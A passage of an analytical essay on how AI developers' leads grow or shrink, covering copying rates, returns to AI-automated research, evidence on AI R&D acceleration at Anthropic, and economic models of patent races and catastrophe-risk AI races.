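A leader can slow down and keep its lead, provided it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the model, the leader can cut the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to just under 1% before the follower would eventually overtake it. But a leader that slows this much has almost no margin if the follower speeds up.

### Calibrated values and measured ones

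Gan got the 10.6% and the 81% by choosing δ and the follower's research speed so that the model would reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. He did not measure either figure, so they are not findings about AI. Both targets come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. They put the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They reasoned that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The one-year estimate is their own judgement and is untested, because nobody has seen a leader halt.

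The result changes a lot across the group's own range for the lead. The table uses the constant-speed formula and holds the catch-up time at 12 months.

| Lag | Share of the follower's progress from copying | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 24% a month |
| 6 months | 80% | 13% a month |
| 8 months | 58% | 7% a month |

The six-month row differs slightly from the full model because research in the full model speeds up during the catch-up. Choosing two values to match two targets guarantees a perfect fit, so the fit isn't evidence that the equation is right.

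One consequence of the calibration can be checked. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, it gives the follower as much research progress as the leader would get from 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If Chinese developers devote much more than that to research, and use it about as well as the leader would, the model attributes too much of their progress to copying and overstates how long they would need to catch up.

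### Matching the form to the case

When rivals are close, the choice of copying equation hardly matters. At an R of 1.2, Nelson-Phelps copying adds 20% of δ to the follower's growth and logistic copying adds 17%, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in δ. Nelson-Phelps is the sensible choice here because it is simplest. If the follower is several times behind, or the leader's growth may accelerate sharply, the logistic form is the safer assumption unless there is reason to think copying stays easy however far behind the follower is.

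An estimate of δ applies only to the form of copying it was estimated with. Suppose copying makes a follower at half the leader's level grow by 2% a year. That implies a δ of 2% with Nelson-Phelps copying and 4% with logistic copying. The choice of form also depends on the scale. On a scale where equal steps multiply the odds of solving a task by the same factor, such as CAISI's, closing a fixed share of the gap resembles log-gap copying. The follower starts below zero on the index in *Agreements Have a Clock*, so that index doesn't support ratios, and its 10.6% cannot be used in the formula R = 1 + g/δ.

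A change in the leader's speed would provide the best evidence that a form is wrong. The table shows the ratio and the lag at which each form settles if δ is 4% a year and the follower does no research.

| Leader's growth | Nelson-Phelps copying | Log-gap copying | Logistic copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.25, 22 years | 1.28, 25 years | 1.33, 29 years |
| 2% a year | 1.5, 20 years | 1.65, 25 years | 2, 35 years |
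| 3% a year | 1.75, 19 years | 2.12, 25 years | 4, 46 years |
| 20% a year | 6, 9 years | 148, 25 years | no limit |

When the leader speeds up, the lag shrinks with Nelson-Phelps copying, stays the same with log-gap copying and grows with logistic copying. Epoch's average lags for open-weight AI models look roughly constant. If AI progress sped up over that time, a constant lag fits log-gap copying best. But the margin of error is wide, and the developers of open-weight models may also have increased their research, so the figures don't rule out the other two equations.

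Followers may also catch up without copying the leader. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that AI developers improve more in the categories where they lag behind competitors, which any of these equations would predict. But in their model, developers invest only in their own research and can still converge, because each further improvement is harder to get. One could separate copying from this effect by comparing how fast followers at the same level advance when the leader is slightly ahead and when it is far ahead. Copying should make them advance faster in the second case. If they advance at the same speed, most of the apparent δ comes from early improvements being easier.

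Once a follower draws level with the leader, it has nothing left to copy, so its speed from then on also shows how much research it does itself. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that speed would drop to about 13% of what the leader could manage from the same position. If a real follower caught up and then kept pace, it must have been doing much more of its own research than the model assumes.

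## Estimating how much a lead speeds up further progress

In the equations for the leader and the follower, β sets how strongly an actor's growth rate rises with its own level. Economists seldom estimate β directly, but it follows from two quantities they do estimate: how much extra research speeds up progress, and how much harder each advance makes the next one.

### The research production function

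Romer's model in *Endogenous Technological Change*, published in its final form in 1990, made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers. If a country doubled its researchers, its technology would grow twice as fast from then on. Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that history looked different. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and growth had not sped up. He proposed a more general equation, which we can write as

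growth rate of technology = c × S^λ × A^(−b)

Here S is research input, A is the level of technology and c sets the overall pace. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, a research team of fixed size produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled. Romer's model is the case where λ is 1 and b is 0.

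With human researchers, growth settles at λ/b times the growth rate of the research workforce. If λ is 1, b is 2 and the workforce grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. This growth never accelerates, because better technology does not produce more researchers.

AI could change that. If a developer makes its software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

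growth rate of technology = c × A^(λ − b)

So β = λ − b, and growth accelerates if λ/b is above 1. The strength of the acceleration depends on both λ/b and λ.

| λ | b | λ/b | β | Compared with the last doubling, the next takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 29% less time |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 13% less time |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 7% less time |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.5 | 41% more time |

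### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) is the best-known evidence on b. It defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, measured as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. It found that research effort in the American economy as a whole had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Keeping the number of transistors per computer chip doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

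*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by Thorstad, uses the chip figure to argue that self-improving AI will not keep accelerating. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that the problems themselves get harder, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty as humans.

That seems right, but falling research productivity doesn't show whether β is positive. An 18-fold fall over 43 years is about 7% a year, while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year, so b is about 0.2 (7/35) and, if λ is 1, λ/b is about 5. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5% a year and technology grew by less than 2%, so b is about 3 and λ/b is about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but if machines had done the research and their number had risen with A, growth would have accelerated in chips and slowed in the economy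 as a whole.

Thorstad also objects that the calculation for chips treats a doubling of transistors as a doubling of research input. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of oil reservoirs. If research ability doubled only each time A rose tenfold, S would grow as A^0.3, and β would be 0.3λ − b. The objection is weaker where better technology yields more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones, since two copies of a researcher are twice the input however we measure intelligence.

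### Returns to AI software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson asked whether AI progress could accelerate through better software alone, without more chips. They looked at how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of cumulative research input, which corresponds to λ/b. They concluded that the feedback could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns, but stressed that the estimates were uncertain. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden later in 2025 used a median of 1.2 for this ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

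If λ is 1, that range implies a β between −1.5 and 0.7, with a median of 0.17, so the data on software returns don't even show whether β is positive or negative. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated returns of about 0.8, on the low side of the range, for one of the better-documented cases, the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers log their tests publicly. It is hard to say how well a chess engine represents AI research in general.

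All these estimates also come from years when researchers were getting more computing power for their experiments. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may therefore have come from this extra computing power, which a software-only feedback loop would not have.

### What the figures on AI-led research measure

By 2026, researchers could study AI systems that were doing a good deal of AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model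 graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

The 26% measures who does the work, as judged by the model doing it, and not how much faster the work goes. If it is a share of working time, tasks are done one after another, and Claude finishes its part instantly, the work would still take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller if people must check everything it does.

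Another of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and the company compared its choices with the human researchers'. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Better choices at these points should make experiments more productive, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

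The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining model performance, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

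The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling METR reports comes on top of that earlier jump. But the earlier jump shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without much help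 from AI systems doing research, so a benchmark trend alone isn't enough to determine which of the two caused a speedup.

### Whether scarce compute caps the effect

AI researchers can propose and code experiments quickly, but the experiments need chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much research labour must speed up for the pace of overall progress to double. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's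 estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

AI might make researchers ten times as fast but only double the pace of progress. Using the tenfold figure in the equation for β would then greatly overstate the leader's advantage.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the doubling is due to AI. He argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips for experiments once AI made them more productive. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In that formula, if labour and research compute both rise fourfold, labour contributes a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives,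 so figures for its actual research compute would settle much of the disagreement.

Neither calculation implies a cap on how much extra labour can speed up progress. With Greenblatt's formula and a fixed stock of chips, ten times the labour still gives 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times gives 12.6. A cap exists only if labour can't keep substituting for compute. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the running time can be cut to nothing but the last tenth can't be cut at all, so it can run at most ten times as fast.

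Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, more AI labour can always make up for scarce chips, while below 1 the supply of chips eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic estimate was 2.58, but it fell to about zero when they accounted for the growing compute needs of experiments near the frontier. Data on four companies over eleven years is too limited to show which estimate is right. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a software lead can keep compounding for a long time. Otherwise, the actor with the most chips has the advantage.

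### How long acceleration would have to last

Thorstad argues against the idea that AI progress will accelerate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He also cites physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms, and asks for evidence as extraordinary as the claim. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for generalising from a single moment in the history of computing. METR's estimate is open to the same criticism, because one year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence about later years. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but a bottleneck may not be visible until it slows research.

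A lead can benefit from a much shorter burst. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research as a series of development cycles. He divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. These two quantities play much the same roles as λ and b. When the ratio is above 1, improvements compound from one cycle to the next. In one scenario, the ratio rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches broad human-level competence. AI still reaches that level in 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, but the scenario shows that the gains from acceleration can remain after it ends.

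His model also limits how fast a burst can be. An improvement can speed up research only after it goes into a new AI model, so the growth rate of its effect can't exceed ln(ratio)/delay, however much compute a developer adds. With a ratio of 2 and a half-year delay, the effect doubles every six months at best.

Forecasters have been less cautious than Thorstad. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

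They used several methods. Extending recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7, the median date was February 2027, and it was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. These are forecasts, and METR's report was the largest influence on them, so they aren't independent evidence that β is high. Their model didn't predict the 1.7, which could mean that the feedback is stronger than they had assumed or that the 1.7 is too high.

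### Learning by doing

A lead can also compound through production. Workers and engineers find faults and improve the process, so cost falls as cumulative output rises. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that cost fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative output.

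They also found that a firm learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one. Suppose an industry has made ten million chips, of which the leader made four million and a follower one million. If firms learned only from their own output, the leader would have four times the follower's experience and 36% lower costs. If a rival's chip counts for a third as much as a firm's own, the leader has the equivalent of six million chips of experience and the follower four million, so the leader's costs are only 12% lower. The follower gains more because it has more of other firms' output to learn from.

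Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Irwin and Klenow found that experience from one product generation carried over to the next in only two of the seven generations, so a firm that led in one generation usually began the next with little advantage from its experience.

Learning by doing can accelerate, but only if sales respond strongly to price. With a 20% learning rate, cost is proportional to cumulative output to the power −0.32. If price falls in proportion to cost and the market isn't growing for other reasons, cumulative output grows at a rising percentage rate only if a 1% price cut raises sales by more than about 3.1%. Otherwise the leader's costs keep falling, but more and more slowly.

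### When followers can use the improved tool

A technology that speeds up its own development lets whoever has it first pull away only if followers can't buy or copy the improved tool. A company that invents better chip-design software and sells it to every chip maker speeds up the whole industry, including its own rivals.

The difference appears when Burtsev extends his model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at one of two labs leads, after allowing for research getting harder, to further improvements worth 0.8 as much at the same lab in the next cycle and 0.4 as much at the other. Neither lab could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.8 is below 1, but together they produce 1.2. In a second case, the labs are separate, and an improvement at lab A leads to further improvements worth 1.2 as much, all at lab A. The table follows one improvement that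 starts at lab A.

| Cycle | A, connected | B, connected | A, separate | B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 0 |

The total grows by 20% per cycle whether the labs are separate or connected. When they are separate, A gets all of it. When they are connected, A's advantage from the improvement has almost disappeared by the third cycle, even though progress is accelerating. For two labs like these, progress accelerates if what a lab keeps plus what it passes on exceeds 1, but a lead grows only if what it keeps minus what it passes on exceeds 1.

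Burtsev's own scenarios show a similar contrast. In one, three closed laboratories share little and the strongest is right at the threshold, so they gradually diverge. In another, three laboratories share a lot and each is below the threshold. With 20% less research effort, the sharing laboratories still go from broad human-level competence to far beyond it in 2.8 years, while the closed ones take 6.1 years. These parameters are illustrative too, but they show that fast acceleration in a field is not evidence that its leader is pulling away.

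To estimate β for a particular leader, we therefore need to compare its tools with the ones its followers can get. We can do this roughly using Lifland and colleagues' figures. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, the leader's tools in November would speed up progress 1.42 times as much as those of a follower still using May's tools. If the leader's level doubled over those six months, β would be about 0.5, and if it quadrupled, about 0.25.

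This estimate is probably high. The forecasters set the 1.2 as a condition on their model, and the 1.7 would be lower if Tadepalli is right about research compute. A follower that can buy the leader's newest model would also have tools less than six months old. Even at a β of 0.5, a small lead widens only if copying closes the gap at less than half the follower's own growth rate. Anthropic seems to take such leakage seriously, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

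## Judging whether the leader or the follower will invest more

A high β lets the leader advance faster, but the leader also needs a reason to invest. A firm that already sells the best product may gain little by replacing it, while a follower with nothing to protect may gain a lot. If the leader invests less as a result, its lead can shrink even if no knowledge leaks. Suppose β is 0.5, the leader's level is twice the follower's, and each firm's growth is proportional to the share of its resources it devotes to research. With equal shares, the leader grows 41% faster. If the leader's share falls below about 71% of the follower's, the follower grows faster.

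### Protecting old profits

Suppose a firm is the only supplier of a product and will earn $60 million from it, while a better version would earn a sole supplier $100 million. The firm would gain only $40 million by inventing the better version, because it would give up its earnings from the old one. An outsider whose version drove the old one off the market would gain the full $100 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Arrow (1962) made the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

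Arrow's supplier faces no threat from an outsider. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) considers a supplier who knows that an outsider will invent the better version if it doesn't. Suppose the old version could still compete with the new one, so that the outsider would earn $50 million and the supplier $20 million. By inventing first, the supplier would earn $100 million, so it would pay up to $80 million to do so. The outsider would pay at most $50 million. The supplier would pay more because a sole supplier earns more than two competitors combined, here $100 million against $70 million.

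Gilbert and Newbery modeled invention as an auction in which the higher bidder is certain to get the patent. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1983) made success uncertain. The leader then keeps earning from its old product until somebody succeeds, which may take years, so how much it invests depends on how soon it expects to lose those earnings anyway. The table uses the same figures to show the most a leader would pay for a project that is sure to work.

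| Chance that the follower succeeds otherwise | If the new version takes the whole market | If the old version can still compete |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million | $40 million |
| 25% | $55 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $70 million | $60 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $80 million |

If the leader has no project of its own, a follower would pay up to $100 million if the new version takes the whole market, and up to $50 million if the old one can still compete. So the leader has more reason to invest than the follower only if its old product would survive and the follower has a better than 25% chance of succeeding. In Reinganum's full model, the leader similarly invests less than its challenger when the new technology would take over the market.

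The replacement effect is probably weak for language models. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that their developers have little to protect them from competition. Each pays to build a better model, and customers soon switch to a competitor's. A leader therefore has few lasting profits to lose by replacing its own product. But Trammell also warned that if every model loses its customers quickly, developers may not earn back what they spent. That would discourage both the leader and the follower from investing.

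### Races with several stages

Most important technologies take several advances, and rivals can often watch each other's progress. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny lead can then end the race. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the leader needs to spend another $40 million to finish, and the follower needs to spend $45 million. If the leader can see everything the follower does, it can match any burst of spending, and it always has less left to spend. The follower expects to lose if it competes, so it gives up immediately. The leader can then slow down to the pace it would choose with no rival. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found similar behaviour when firms take turns to move.

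The follower stays in the race if it might get ahead before the leader can respond. It could do this by leapfrogging, or passing the leader in a single move. If a $20 million project has a 30% chance of leapfrogging the leader and winning the $100 million prize, its average payoff is $30 million, so it is worth trying. Working in secret has a similar effect, because the follower may already be ahead by the time the leader notices.

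In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a race in which progress is random. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. The table shows this for a small race with a prize worth 1, in which neither firm minds waiting. Effort x costs a firm x²/2 per year and completes its next stage at an average rate of x per year.

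| Stages left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| One each | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Leader one, follower two | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Leader one, follower three | 0.17 | 0.07 |

A follower one stage behind wins about one time in five. It tries less hard than the leader because completing a stage only draws it level, while the leader's next stage wins the prize. The leader also relaxes, because its rival is less of a threat, though it would relax less if it wanted the prize soon. The leader's advantage tends to grow in this race. Total effort is more than five times as high when the firms are level as when they are two stages apart.

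### Why level rivals often try hardest

Races like this end when somebody wins, but in most industries there is always another advance to make. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2001) models industries with two firms each. A follower must draw level before it can take the lead. It can draw level through its own research or by imitation, which succeeds at an average rate of h per year.

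In the simplest version, a leader can get only one step ahead, and it does no research once it is there. This approximates an industry with very large innovations, where a single step gives the leader almost all the profit available. Suppose the leader earns 10 a year, level firms earn 3 each and a follower earns nothing. A level firm gains 7 a year by moving ahead, while a follower gains only 3 by drawing level. The table shows the model's results if the interest rate is 5% and research that succeeds at a rate of x per year costs 50x².

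| Imitation rate h | Research rate of each level firm | Follower's research rate | Share of time with no leader | Frontier advances per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 21% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 31% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 54% | 17 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 89% | 11 |

Easier imitation makes every firm do less research, because a lead doesn't last as long. But it also keeps firms level more often, and level firms do the most research. A little imitation therefore makes the frontier advance faster than none would, but very easy imitation slows it down because firms have little reason to invent anything. So a leader's fast progress is weak evidence that it has kept its knowledge to itself.

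The model's prediction changes when innovations are small and the firms' products differ somewhat. The leader then does about as much research as a firm level with its rival, while a follower five steps behind does about five times as much. This is because Aghion and colleagues assume that one success closes a gap of any size, so a follower further behind has more to gain. In Harris and Vickers' race, the follower has to complete every stage and gets discouraged. Which prediction applies depends on whether a follower can go straight to the latest technology or has to repeat the leader's steps.

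A follower's investment also depends on what it expects to earn after it catches up. If the products are so alike that firms with equal technology compete their profits down to zero, catching up is worth nothing by itself, and in the model with small innovations the follower does almost no research.

### Evidence from firms and industries

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) is the best-known test of these ideas. They compared British firms' patents with competition in their industries, and found the most innovation at intermediate levels of competition. They argued that when competition is mild, many industries have firms with similar technology, which innovate to get ahead of each other, but when it is fierce, more industries have a clear leader and a follower that gains too little from catching up.

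Later studies have cast doubt on the inverted-U curve. *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (Correa, 2012) found that the relationship changed in the early 1980s and that the inverted U disappeared after allowing for this. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data. Hashmi suggested that American industries had fewer technologically level firms. That explanation would fit the theory, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute with this kind of data.

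There is better evidence that the effect of competition depends on the gap between rivals than that innovation follows a particular curve as competition rises. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) had people play firms in a laboratory experiment. More competition made level firms invest more and followers invest less, especially when the game was short. So it seems safer to ask how far apart two rivals are, and what each would gain from its next advance, than to rely on an overall measure of competition.

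Akcigit and Ates (2020) used a similar theory to explain why American markets have become more concentrated and productivity growth has slowed. They argue that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to those behind them. Followers then put less pressure on leaders, who have less reason to experiment and innovate. So slower copying can make a lead more secure while making the leader advance more slowly.

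They inferred this mostly from a model, since nobody measures the spread of knowledge between firms directly. They fitted the model to the American economy, changed one possible cause at a time, such as taxes or the cost of starting a firm, and compared the results with what had happened. Slower diffusion matched the whole set of trends best. The growing concentration of patents among large firms also fits their account. But they could test only the causes they had included in the model. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) attributes several of the same trends to falling interest rates, which in its model encourage leaders to invest more than followers do.

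### Races that could end in disaster

Recent models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster that harms every developer. This possibility can keep a follower in a race it would otherwise abandon. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

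Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race. Suppose winning is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the race has a 40% chance of causing one that costs every firm 300. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 60. But if the others will race anyway and the risk stays the same, a firm that leaves can expect to lose 120, while one that stays with a 10% chance of winning can expect to lose 114. It stays if racing costs it less than 6.

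The follower may also have more reason to take risks than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out when each of two countries would hold off from racing to superintelligence if the other did too. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning if both hold off, and either country can double its odds by racing alone, but a country that races and wins has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If losing has a value of zero, the leader holds off when a catastrophe would be at least half as bad as winning is good. The follower gains more from racing because it would otherwise probably lose, so it holds off only when a catastrophe would be at least 2.5 times as bad as winning is good.

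*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. A firm gains from going further as long as each step raises its profits, in percentage terms, by more than it raises the risk of disaster. A further step is worth at least as much to a firm with a rival as to a firm alone, so the leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would. If each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, because a firm that stops first could fall a long way behind before its rival notices and stops too.

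*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model by the same economists, in which firms can change speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leader's technology is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a fixed speed, so the follower adds no risk by catching up. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader may pause while the follower keeps going at full speed, so the lead shrinks without any copying.

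The same model shows how a firm can build a lead in secret. If each firm's internal progress becomes public only after a delay, one firm can race while its rival still believes both are holding back. Suppose the safety threshold advances at half the firms' top speed, and both firms have been keeping pace with it. With a one-year delay, a firm that secretly races builds a lead equal to six months of progress at top speed before its rival finds out. If the rival then races too, the lead stays the same.

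Whether this temptation ruins mutual restraint depends on the disaster risk and the delay. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, firms discount future profits by 30% a year, and the disaster risk is constant whenever the leader is past the threshold. If that risk is below 5% a year, restraint fails with any delay. At 6%, it can last only if the delay is below about 10 months, and at 7.5%, below about 32 months. At 10% or more, it can survive any delay. These figures are only illustrations, and the model leaves out copying, which would make the secret lead less valuable because it would not last.

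### How people behave when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to their position in a race. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

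People chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices, so neither of the researchers' two main preregistered hypotheses was supported. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. If both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter.

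The effect of position is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it seems to reverse for players who had just chosen unsafe development. The experiment also measured risk-taking with a fixed budget, so it can't show whether a real follower would raise more money or hire more researchers. But it suggests that followers don't simply give up when they can still gain ground by taking risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models as players and found that they used more extreme strategies than people had.

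### Signs to look for

If followers start to stop competing, the lead has probably become large enough to discourage them. A follower may stop competing without closing down, for example by buying the leader's product instead of developing its own, or by moving into a niche. The leader's position is then safer, but its progress may slow because it faces less competition.

A leader that coasts may spend a falling share of its revenue on research, or hold back finished improvements until a rival gets close. Long gaps between releases are weaker evidence of coasting, because the leader may be using better technology in private. The number of researchers it employs and the computing power it gives them are better guides, but outsiders seldom have reliable figures for either.

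If close rivalry is driving investment, both firms should spend more when the gap narrows. But they would also spend more if the technology became more promising for everyone. Rivalry is the more likely reason if a rival makes an unexpected advance in one product and the leader soon moves money and staff to that product rather than others.

AI currently looks more like a close race than one that followers have abandoned. Trammell describes developers who keep paying for better models despite losing customers quickly, and Raman, Fang and Chen found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail competitors. Neither observation shows how much each developer would spend if the gap changed. A follower can also stay in the race cheaply if it gets most of its progress by copying, so staying in is stronger evidence of willingness to invest when a follower has to pay for most of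 its own research.

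## Estimating how fast knowledge leaks through ordinary channels

A follower that copies cheaply can stay close to the leader without spending much on research. Most copying requires no theft, because knowledge also spreads through lawful or openly available channels. These channels largely determine δ, the rate of copying in the follower's equation.

| Channel | What it carries | What the follower still lacks |
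|---|---|---|
| Publications | Methods and results | Failed attempts and practical details |
| Patents | A description of how the invention works | The right to use it until the patent expires |
| Staff who change employers | Know-how, including what didn't work | The old employer's equipment and data |
| Suppliers | Better machines and materials | The leader's way of using them |
| Products on sale | A finished design that engineers can take apart | The process that made it |
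| News that something works | Confidence that the effort can succeed | The method |

News that a rival has succeeded carries the least information, but it can determine whether a follower tries at all. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. A firm that gives it a 20% chance expects to get $60 million back, so it doesn't start. If a rival then succeeds and the firm raises its estimate to 50%, it expects $150 million and goes ahead without knowing how the rival did it.

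### How quickly firms copy each other

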